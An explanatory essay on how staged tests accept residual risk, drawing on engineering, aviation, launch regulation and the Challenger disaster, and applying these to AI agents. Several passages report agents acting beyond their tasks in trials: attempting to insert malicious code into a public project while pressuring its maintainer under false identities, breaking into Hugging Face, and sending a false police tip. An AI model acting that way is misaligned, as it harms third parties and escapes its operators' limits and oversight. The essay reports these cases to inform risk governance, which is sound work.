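# Accepting risk in staged tests of AI systems: norms, incidents and oversight

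## What is a staged test, and what does accepting its risk mean?

A staged test is a trial in which exposure to a technology widens in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last. Drug makers and aircraft builders work this way, and companies that develop advanced AI models do so more loosely. Before each step, someone has to decide that the remaining danger is small enough to go on. Safety engineers call that decision risk acceptance.

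Tests go in steps because some faults appear only in use. Engineers testing a new design of footbridge over a canal and its towpath, for example, can calculate loads and pile sandbags on the deck. But sandbags can't show whether several hundred people falling into step would set the deck swinging. Finding that out may take several hundred people, and the test that would reveal the fault could also hurt somebody. Staging keeps the number of people on the deck small while the engineers know least, though it does not remove this difficulty.

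Real technologies have the same problem. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in the United States started a serious fire while using a candle to look for leaks. The sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) point out in *Society as a laboratory* that the main American reactor safety study, published a year earlier, had not considered burning cable insulation as the start of a major accident. When engineers later ran simulations that included the candle, which no analyst had thought to model before, they found unexpected weaknesses in almost every American reactor.

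### The terms, on one bridge

Suppose the city tests its footbridge in four stages: with sandbags, then twenty of the builder's staff, then two hundred invited volunteers, then the public. The stages are separated by gates. A gate is a decision point with criteria and a person or body that decides whether to go on to the next stage. For this bridge, the criterion is that the deck moves no more than ten millimetres sideways, and the city's chief engineer decides.

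An incident is an event that breaches the limits of the test or causes harm. If the deck moves twenty-five millimetres, that is an incident even if nobody is hurt. It is also an incident if a bolt drops from the deck and injures a cyclist on the towpath. The cyclist is a third party, meaning someone exposed to the test without having agreed to take part. If the same bolt lands on an empty path, the event is a near miss.

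After the builder fits dampers and caps the number of walkers, some chance of a dangerous swing remains. This is the residual risk. The chief engineer accepts it by recording what it is and signing the decision to go ahead. An engineer who opened the bridge without thinking about sway would run the same risk without having accepted it. Risk tolerance is the level of risk the city will bear. The city may write that level down, which some industries do as a number, or only show it by what it does.

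In October 2026 three US agencies, among them the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave some of these terms an AI version in a set of voluntary practices. They concern agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by one or more agents that compromises the operator's limits on the task or human oversight, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. "Uninstructed" leaves out actions that an attacker planted, for instance by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. (The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where others write "AI"; a presidential order requires it, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST,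 NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

The definition does not require harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects and people online. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that investigators found no resulting harm. Under the American definition this looks like a control incident, because the agent had already left the limits of its task, though someone used to counting injuries would call it a near miss. The ten runs don't show how often commercial products misbehave, because the Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards.

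Under the same practices, organisations should start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. When an organisation recovers from an incident, it should also document its decisions and the residual risks, as the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026).

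### From training to general release

An AI model usually passes through five stages, though developers differ in how sharply they separate them.

| Stage | What happens | Who takes part | Who else the model may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer adjusts the model on data and practice tasks, some of them with working tools | The developer's staff | Owners of any outside system that the practice environment can reach |
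| Evaluation | Staff and outside testers measure what the model can do, sometimes with safeguards reduced | Staff and testers | The same owners, and anyone an agent contacts |
| Internal deployment | Employees use the model in their own work | Employees | Customers whose data or software the company handles |
| Limited release | A chosen group of outsiders gets access | Those users | Their clients, patients and correspondents |
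| General release | Anyone the developer admits may use it | The public | People who never chose to use it |

On the footbridge, each gate lets more people onto the deck. The table suggests a similar widening, which is roughly right for a model that only answers questions. Before release, such a model has few readers, and any harm it does has to pass through one of them. But an agent with an open internet connection and a working account can write to a stranger or break into a stranger's server during its first week of training. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, separate what surrounds an AI system into its deployment context (the use and the setting), its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions (what its operators authorise it to do with those means). None of these depends on how many customers the model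 has.

Before release, then, outsiders are protected by the isolation of the test environment, which can be weaker than the testers believe. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, among them Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that agents broke into in July. In some of Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet while the models were told that they were in an offline simulation. The tally comes from someone who sells security and covers only what developers chose to disclose, but it is enough to show that an AI system can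 harm outsiders before it is released.

### Society as a laboratory

The people on the towpath had not agreed to take part in a bridge test. Krohn and Weyer built a general argument about such situations. They say society allows scientists to be wrong in the laboratory, and does not hold them responsible for the consequences, on the understanding that they can reverse or interrupt an operation or that its effects are too small to matter. Complex technologies do not meet these conditions, because their behaviour depends on surroundings that no laboratory reproduces, such as tired operators, unusual weather or a candle. Putting them to use therefore produces knowledge that nobody could have gained beforehand, and society bears the consequences of the errors. Krohn and Weyer conclude that this is an experiment, whatever the builders call it, and that responsibility for it needs to be redistributed.

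They grant that accidents are unintended, but argue that an accident can still be part of an experiment. A theory of safety needs events to confirm or refute it, and the events that count are the accidents it is meant to prevent. They reserve the word "experiment" for cases with hypotheses about what will happen, a situation arranged so that someone can observe the effects, and an organised research process. Where there is no such process, they would rather speak of hazardous change. By that standard, a developer who releases a model and does not look at what follows is not conducting an experiment.

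In the natural sciences, the experimenter stands outside the system and intervenes in it. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2016) argues that the idea of such an outside controller is doubtful for a new technology in society. For AI, this difficulty is greater at the later stages, because a training run has an identifiable owner who can end it, but no one can end the experiment once thousands of firms have built the model into their products.

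### What would make the experiment acceptable?

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel asked under what conditions such experiments are permissible. He calls a technology experimental when there is too little operating experience to judge its benefits and risks. He starts from David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma that people can still change a technology early on, but don't know its effects until it is too entrenched to change easily. Trying harder to predict those effects helps only to a limited extent. The alternative is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it, which is the ethical case for staged testing.

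For the terms themselves he went through three codes for research on human beings (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule), sorted their articles under the principles of medical ethics and adapted them to technology. Sixteen conditions came out. To avoid harm, experimenters should:

- exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks;
- monitor the trial, with care for privacy;
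- be able and willing to adapt or stop it;
- contain risks as far as reasonably possible;
- scale up deliberately;
- keep the set-up flexible, so that society does not get locked in;
- avoid experiments that undermine resilience.

The trial should have a reasonable prospect of benefiting society, and responsibilities should be clearly divided. The people exposed should be informed, have some influence over the trial and be able to withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Fairness also requires protecting vulnerable people, distributing hazards and benefits fairly, and reversing harm or, if that isn't possible, compensating for it.

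Van de Poel deliberately leaves individual consent off the list. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology will affect, and even if they could, asking each person would give every individual a veto, however large the benefit to the rest. People also can't give informed consent before the relevant information exists. Earlier writers on engineering ethics had suggested seeking consent from a representative group. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous would restore the veto, while a majority vote would not really be informed consent. He therefore splits consent into three conditions: individuals are informed, a legitimate public body gives approval, and safeguards prevent the majority from sacrificing the few.

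Before release, an AI developer can meet several of the conditions on harm. It can begin with a few agents in a closed environment, log what they do and shut them down. But it has to notice a problem before it can stop it, and that has sometimes been slow. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. Because testers must also exhaust other means of learning, those who connect an agent to the live internet should explain why a simulated internet would not be enough. After release, stopping gets harder, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. Monitoring then depends partly on users. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling their individual reports, but says researchers and companies have yet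 to build such a system.

AI trials do worst on the conditions on autonomy. Employees and selected customers can learn about a test and leave it. The maintainer in the British case had a say only because the agent happened to need his or her approval, and the owner of a server that an agent breaks into has no say. People do not always have a choice after release either. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University said that patients can learn that AI is being used in their care but cannot currently opt out of it. Sign-off by a company's own leadership does not meet the condition of approval by a legitimate public body.

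These gaps are not inherent in AI. Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, turned the sixteen conditions into procedures for trials in schools and universities. The procedures include gradual testing, detection of side-effects, explainability and democratic oversight. They recommend scaling up step by step for tools that leave the teacher in charge, and require it from the level at which teachers hand oversight to the software. Ethics committees can escalate a worrying case to a public committee. But education already has ethics committees, and its trials have a definite set of participants, unlike tests of an agent on the open internet.

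Defenders of AI developers can fairly reply that ordinary product launches would also fail some of these conditions. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) gives the example of the first iPhone, which went on sale without anyone insisting on a review of its likely effects on society, whereas a new cancer drug would have faced a decade of trials. Oakley goes further in *Experimentation and social interventions* and holds that every professional intervention in people's lives raises essentially the same questions about acceptability and effectiveness. If nearly everything fails the conditions, they may be too strict.

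Van de Poel partly answers this, because he offers the conditions as obligations that stronger reasons can override, not as a checklist. Being experimental is also a matter of degree, as the textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* notes, and even a new bridge is slightly experimental. The reply is therefore a fairly good argument against holding every chatbot to all sixteen conditions, but a much weaker one for agents before release. Unlike a phone on sale in 2007, such an agent can break into the computers of people who never chose to use it, and a developer running a closed test controls its set-up far more fully than any company controls a product on the market. Outsiders get nothing in return from the test, so the least they can expect is that the developer contains it and is able to stop it.

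### The tolerance on paper and the tolerance in practice

Missy Cummings, of George Mason University, told the same National Academies workshop that people define and measure risk, while safety is a social construct made of agreed levels of acceptable risk. Aiha Nguyen, of the research institute Data & Society, added that power can determine how much risk counts as acceptable and who bears it. A written agreement on acceptable risk may also differ from the one people act on.

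In the bridge example, the standard allows the deck to move ten millimetres. With two hundred volunteers on it, the deck moves fourteen, nobody falls, and the chief engineer opens the bridge on schedule. The written limit is still ten, but the city has shown that it will tolerate at least fourteen. If the engineer had recorded the excess, explained why it was tolerable and signed for it, this would have been risk acceptance, whether or not the decision was a good one. With no such record, the limit has in effect changed without anyone deciding to change it.

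Krohn and Weyer describe something close to this in the early space shuttle programme. Because further testing was expensive, the shuttle flew several times before anyone had confirmed that it was reliable enough for a crew. Those flights then became a justification for lower standards of reliability. NASA later removed the ejector seats that had protected the first astronauts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the wider process in which an anomaly that causes no disaster gradually becomes normal.

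An organization's actual risk tolerance is harder to determine than its written one, because it shows only in events that somebody reported. Cristina Banks, of the University of California, Berkeley, warned the workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can teach them not to report. If the bridge crew gets a bonus for a month without accidents, the chief engineer may never hear about the bolt on the empty towpath. The same applies to an AI developer. To compare its published limits with the ones it follows in practice, an outsider would need to know which test runs crossed a limit and whether the company stopped them.

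## How much risk have other industries accepted, and who signs for it?

A chief engineer who signs for a residual risk needs a standard to compare it with. On the footbridge, someone chose ten millimetres of sway. Regulators of more dangerous technologies have chosen their standards by looking at the risks people already tolerate, by weighing the cost of further precautions against the lives they would save, or by setting a maximum and refusing anything above it. Most combine these methods.

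### Inferring the limit from past behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies through long trial and error, and that accident statistics could reveal that balance. He estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, put a money value on the benefits, and compared the two. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose than from ones that others imposed on them. The risk they accepted also rose roughly as the cube of the benefit. If Starr was right, the designer of a new technology can use such data to estimate how much risk people will accept from it.

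Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues disputed this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). People may put up with a risk without having agreed to it. Judged by past behaviour, workers in a dusty mill would count as having accepted the dust even if the town had no other employer or they had never heard that dust was dangerous. The researchers instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies directly. The participants generally thought the current risks too high, though the level of risk they would accept did rise with the benefit, as Starr had supposed. The sample was too small and particular to set a national limit, but the results suggest that people may be bearing risks they would refuse if asked.

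### Tolerable, unless a precaution costs far too much

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published its first document on tolerable risk in February 1988, comparing nuclear risks with others. Sir Frank Layfield had recommended this after his inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station. The general version, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), sorts risks into three bands. Unacceptable risks are those that no benefit can justify, except in unusual circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks are about as large as the risks people ignore in daily life. Tolerable risks lie between these two bands, and people will bear them for a benefit provided that someone has assessed them properly, reviews them periodically and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

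The HSE gives figures for the edges of the bands for the risk of death. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". For both, a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. The HSE calls these figures guidelines and warns against using them as rigid benchmarks, but industry relies on them widely, as the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

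The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) gets its meaning from a 1949 judgment about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and allowed the owner to leave out a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the extreme examples of spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, which is grossly disproportionate, and spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which is not.

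Most cases lie between these. Suppose a chemical plant has twenty years left to run, and a new valve would halve the yearly chance of an explosion that kills ten people, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. Over that time the valve would save, on average, 10 × 0.00025 × 20 = 0.05 of a life. In 2001 the HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so the benefit is worth £50,000. A valve costing £150,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British test the operator might well have to install it anyway, because the operator has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and three times the benefit may not be enough. The multiple isn't fixed, but it should grow with the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, mentioned a suggested upper value of ten for major-accident sites.

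Inspectors usually compare a firm's precautions with established good practice and seldom need this arithmetic. A firm that wants to do something different must show that its method works at least as well. If a new technology has no established practice of its own, the firm must follow whatever existing practice applies, ask what more it could do, and either do it or justify leaving it out. A developer of AI agents would be in this position if the same test applied to it.

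The HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), far below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often makes a risk unacceptable before it reaches the limit. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license commercial adventure centres, although the historical death rate was low and licensing was normally used for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants.

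Regulators also accept more risk for what already exists than for what is new. The HSE advises against some new housing near chemical plants at levels of risk that it would not make an existing neighbourhood pay to remove, because refusing permission costs relatively little. Dutch limits are ten times stricter for new facilities than for existing ones, according to Water Power Magazine's *Table 3*, an undated list of criteria from several countries. This is an argument for setting the limit for staged tests early, since it will be harder to enforce once people have built things that depend on the technology.

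### Numbers for launches, airliners and astronauts

In the United States, commercial rocket companies need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose risk limits are legally binding. Under the FAA's *Safety criteria*, as they stood in August 2026, a company may launch only if the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public is at most 0.0001, an average of one in ten thousand launches at that limit. The chance of any one member of the public becoming a casualty must not exceed one in a million per launch. Staff of neighbouring operations at the launch site may bear twice the collective risk and ten times the individual risk.

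The collective limit is a round number partly for convenience. Older FAA rules allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 the FAA replaced these with a single limit for all three combined, and set separate limits for launch and re-entry. The combined limit is now 100 in a million, compared with 90 for the three old limits added together.

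Airliner designers work to a much smaller number, but for a much narrower event. They must show that each catastrophic failure condition, normally one that would destroy the aircraft and kill people aboard, is "extremely improbable". FAA guidance takes this to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators originally derived the figure from the accident record, much as Starr would have done. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million flight hours. Regulators then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

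Designers must also show that no single failure can cause the catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This second requirement is useful because it doesn't depend on a probability estimate. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found the same combination of fixed guarantees and probability estimates in all five sectors they compared: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines.

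NASA accepts far more risk for astronauts. On commercial crew flights to the International Space Station, the estimated chance of losing the crew must be no more than 1 in 270 over a 210-day mission. NASA lost two space shuttle crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

| Activity | Limit | Counted per | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in Britain | 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Year | A worker |
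| Work in Britain | 1 in 10,000 chance of death | Year | A member of the public |
| US commercial launch | 0.0001 expected casualties | Launch | The public as a whole |
| US commercial launch | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of casualty | Launch | Any one member of the public |
| Airliner | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 for each catastrophic failure condition | Flight hour | Everyone aboard |
| NASA commercial crew flight | 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew | 210-day mission | Astronauts |

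An astronaut on one such mission may face almost four times the risk that the HSE would allow a worker in a year, and about 3,700 times the risk that the FAA allows a bystander at a launch. The second gap is roughly as large as the one Starr found between chosen and imposed risks. The comparison is loose because casualties include injuries as well as deaths, and a mission lasts months.

The third column matters because the American criteria limit the risk from each launch, not the total over a year. Someone who lives beside a launch pad and bears the maximum allowed individual risk at each of a hundred launches a year runs a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. That is the HSE's upper limit for the public, though the FAA's figure includes serious injuries. A company that tests AI agents thousands of times a week would also have to decide whether to limit the risk from each test or the total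 over a period.

### One launch, worked through

To find the expected number of casualties, analysts divide the ground into regions, multiply the chance that debris lands in each region by the number of people it would hit there, and add up the results. The number of people hit is the population density times the casualty area, which is the area in which the debris would kill or seriously injure anyone present.

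A hypothetical rocket passes a coast and has a 1 in 100 chance of veering off course while it is close to land. If it veers, the debris lands in cleared sea 89.8 per cent of the time, on farmland 10 per cent and on a town 0.2 per cent. The casualty area is 0.002 square kilometres. The farmland has 10 people per square kilometre and the town has 1,500.

| Where debris lands | Chance per launch | People hit if it does | Expected casualties |
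|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared sea | 0.00898 | 0 | 0 |
| Farmland | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Town | 0.00002 | 3 | 0.00006 |
| Total | 0.01 | | 0.00008 |

The total is below 0.0001, so the launch meets the collective limit. Three quarters of the risk falls on the town, which debris would reach once in 50,000 launches. If 6,000 people live there, each resident's risk is about one in a hundred million, far below the individual limit.

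The rocket would still not be allowed to fly as it is. The FAA also limits the expected casualties from a foreseeable failure, assuming it happens, to 0.001, so that a company cannot rely entirely on the failure being rare. If this rocket veers, the expected number is 0.00008 ÷ 0.01 = 0.008, eight times the limit. The company could change the route, fit a system that aborts the flight, or satisfy the FAA that the rocket has proved reliable enough.

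The government sets the risk limit and grants the launch licence, but the company appoints an employee as mission director to give final approval on the day. The company must also appoint a safety official who has direct access to the director and authority to monitor compliance independently. The director must ensure that every concern the official raises is addressed. After each flight, the company compares the data with its assumptions and must address any anomaly that matters for public safety before the vehicle flies again.

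### One hazard and its signature

The US military rates risks by severity and likelihood, and the rating determines how senior the person who signs for the risk must be. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the method. The current edition includes a change made in September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). A Joint System Safety Standards Working Group has been considering whether to revise or replace the standard, but the Department of the Air Force (2026) was still citing it in May 2026.

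The standard defines acceptable risk as the risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further precautions. This definition is circular, so a lot depends on who the authority is. Engineers first rate how bad an accident could be and how likely it is, and look up the risk level in a matrix.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
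| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose the army is testing a cargo drone whose battery can catch fire while a soldier is charging it. A fire could kill someone, so the hazard's severity is catastrophic. The engineers expect a fire sometime in the life of a drone, so its probability is occasional, and the risk is rated high on the matrix. They should then consider precautions in a set order: design the hazard out, alter the design to reduce it, add protective devices, add alarms, and finally use signs, training and protective clothing.

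No other battery has the range they need, so the team builds a charging cabinet that cuts the current and contains the flames. After testing the cabinet, they conclude that the chance of a deadly fire is remote. Such a fire would still be catastrophic, so the risk is rated serious. To lower the rating to medium, they would have to show that the fire is improbable, which the standard generally defines as a chance of less than one in a million. The rating can never be low while the hazard exists, because even an improbable catastrophe is rated medium.

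Under the department's acquisition rules, the programme manager may accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the service's senior acquisition official. This is meant to prevent a manager with a deadline from judging a potentially fatal hazard alone. But the manager's own team rates how likely a hazard is, and if it rates the battery fire "improbable" instead of "remote", the manager can accept the risk.

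Someone must accept the risk before people are exposed to it, and the acceptance applies to a particular event, such as a test, with a particular configuration of hardware and software. One system may therefore need several acceptances during testing. This process also comes closer than the others described here to letting the people at risk refuse. For a test, the command responsible for them names a representative equal in rank to the official who accepts the risk, and this representative must formally agree before a serious or high risk is accepted.

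### Where the numbers mislead

In the launch example, the chance of veering off course was 1 in 100. If it is really 1 in 50, the expected casualties double to 0.00016 and the launch is illegal. Hardly anyone could tell those two probabilities apart for a rocket that has never flown. The FAA requires analyses to be at least as cautious as earlier mishaps and tests would suggest, but this helps only when there is such a record. Estimates can be wrong by far more than a factor of two. After the Challenger accident of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttle's eventual record was close to the engineers' figure. A calculation also leaves out any hazard that nobody listed, such as the candle at Browns Ferry, and so understates the total risk.

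Most of the inputs needed to repeat the launch calculation for AI tests don't exist yet. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers' published estimates mostly measure what a model can do, which is a source of risk but only one input to a calculation of harm. For an agent in a test, an analyst would also need the chance that it leaves its task, the chance that the containment then fails, and how many people would be affected and how badly. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of July 2026 gives a rate for the first of these, but only for one set-up with some safeguards off. A later section discusses how well test runs can estimate such a rate. An AI developer that announced a limit of 0.0001 expected casualties today could not credibly show that it had met it.

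Matrices also hide uncertainty by grouping a wide range of values in each cell. "Catastrophic" covers both an accident that kills one soldier and one that kills a thousand, so the drone team's rating would be the same for either. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that this grouping can even lead a matrix to give the larger of two risks the lower rating.

The expected number of deaths has a similar weakness with rare catastrophes. A test with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person and a test with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing 10,000 people both have 0.0001 expected deaths, but few people would call them equally acceptable. The HSE therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents at a single industrial site, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes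 from a political decision about the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the plants' dangers, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements.

Even this criterion may not reflect any special fear of disaster. In its withdrawn guidance, the HSE extended it to other death tolls by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, which keeps the average number of deaths per year the same. On that basis, 500 deaths would be tolerable once in 50,000 years. Whether a society should demand more than this for the largest accidents is a moral question, and the accident record does little to answer it, particularly for accidents that have never happened. The HSE does allow that some consequences may be too extreme to risk at any probability.

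Lastly, regulators set limits to protect people without asking them whether they accept the risk. The risk to residents of the invented town is capped, and the FAA requires the company to tell the public where debris from a normal flight may fall. But unlike the soldiers, the residents have no representative who must agree, and they have little prospect of sharing in the launch's profits. The HSE sets a stricter limit for the public because imposed risks need a stronger justification, but it still chose that limit on the public's behalf. Fischhoff and colleagues' objection therefore applies here too, and calculating the risk more accurately does not resolve it.

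## Why do organisations come to tolerate incidents in trials?

On the invented footbridge, the deck moved fourteen millimetres against a limit of ten and nobody fell, so fourteen will look normal at the next test. Diane Vaughan worked out how this normalization of deviance happens from the records of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. All seven people aboard died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA and its contractor had gradually accepted more damage to one part, mostly by following their own procedures.

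### The O-rings, flight by flight

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came to the launch site in segments. Workers stacked these and sealed each joint, known as a field joint, with two rubber O-rings about 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick. The secondary ring backed up the primary one, and putty shielded both from the burning gas. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch either ring, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

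The first surprise came in 1977, before any shuttle had flown. Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times working pressure. The design analysis had predicted that the joint would close, but it opened by up to 0.052 inches. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable and asked for changes. Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause serious trouble. NASA kept the basic design and settled for larger rings and thicker shims.

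Four flights show what followed.

| Flight | What inspectors found | How NASA and Thiokol justified flying again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Blowholes in the putty had let the gas through, so Thiokol worked on the putty |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints, up to 0.040 inches deep | Analysis put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and in a test a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed |
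| January 1985 | Soot had blown past primary rings in two field joints, on the coldest flight so far | Cold made this likelier, but the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, gas had eaten 0.171 inches into the primary ring and damaged the secondary | A weak leak check had missed a bad seal, and a stronger check would catch the next one |

Vaughan found much the same sequence each time. An inspection revealed unexpected damage. Engineers acknowledged a possible danger, investigated it and found a cause, and often a fix. They worked out how much damage the joint could withstand and widened their definition of acceptable damage to include what they had just seen. The next shuttle then returned safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When another anomaly appeared, they compared it with the damage they had last accepted, although the original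 design had allowed for none.

The engineering in the right-hand column persuaded people because it was real. But a test in which a damaged ring still seals does not explain why rings are getting damaged. Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, objected to managers who described erosion a third of the way into a ring as a safety factor of three. He wrote that if a crack runs a third of the way through a bridge beam that should not crack at all, the bridge has no safety factor. The damage of April 1985 was almost twice the worst that the analysis had allowed for. NASA and Thiokol could have taken this as a reason to distrust the analysis, but they treated the nozzle joint as a separate problem with its own explanation.

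NASA did record the danger. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after discovering the nozzle damage, NASA placed a launch constraint on the boosters, which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the officials above him who approved the Challenger launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Someone had formally accepted the risk each time, but at too low a level. The US military's rules would have required a much more senior official to make that decision for a hazard like this.

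### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected the launch site to get as cold as 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so a ring might not seal before the gas reached it. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers agreed that the forecast temperature was far below any they had data for. That evening the company advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the estimated temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight.

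Mulloy and others at Marshall attacked the reasoning. The most soot had got past the primary rings on the coldest flight, but some had also got past on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol asked for a break to confer in private, during which a senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company came back with a recommendation to launch. The Rogers Commission noted with some surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager, testified that he had decided not to raise the matter with the next level of management.

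The engineers could have made a better argument from the flight record. By the Commission's count, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had O-ring damage, as did every colder launch. There had been 24 launches, so three were colder. (The count leaves out the nozzle joints.) If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the three coldest would be 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22, or about 1 in 58. Investigators chose the dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was. It would still have been a good reason to wait for a warmer day, since the air was at 36°F (2°C) when Challenger lifted off. The engineers' charts had concentrated on the damaged flights, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and show little about the effect of temperature without the undamaged flights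 for comparison.

### Did the managers gamble?

Vaughan argued that repeated analysis and safe returns had convinced both engineers and managers that the risk from the joints was acceptable. She started from the waivers, which the Commission had treated as reckless and NASA insiders regarded as routine, and concluded that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Psych Safety's summary of her book even states that no one broke a rule. The usual account is that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. The Commission was more careful. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, it held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and neither acted promptly nor told senior officials.

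Much of the record supports her. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, testified that one of his charts that night gave the reasons for continuing to fly, and that he had been comfortable with those reasons within the range of past experience. He would hardly have said this if he had thought each flight was a gamble with the crew's lives.

Other parts of the record are harder to fit with Vaughan's account. NASA did not report the O-ring erosion of 1981 to the top-level review before the next flight, or enter it in the system that tracked such anomalies, so it seems to have broken at least one rule. In a July 1985 memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly warned his vice-president that a failure of the joint could kill people. Mulloy told the Commission that "everyone" knew about the O-rings, yet they did not come up in the readiness review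 for Challenger. Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, complained that Vaughan attributed to culture what she should have attributed to power.

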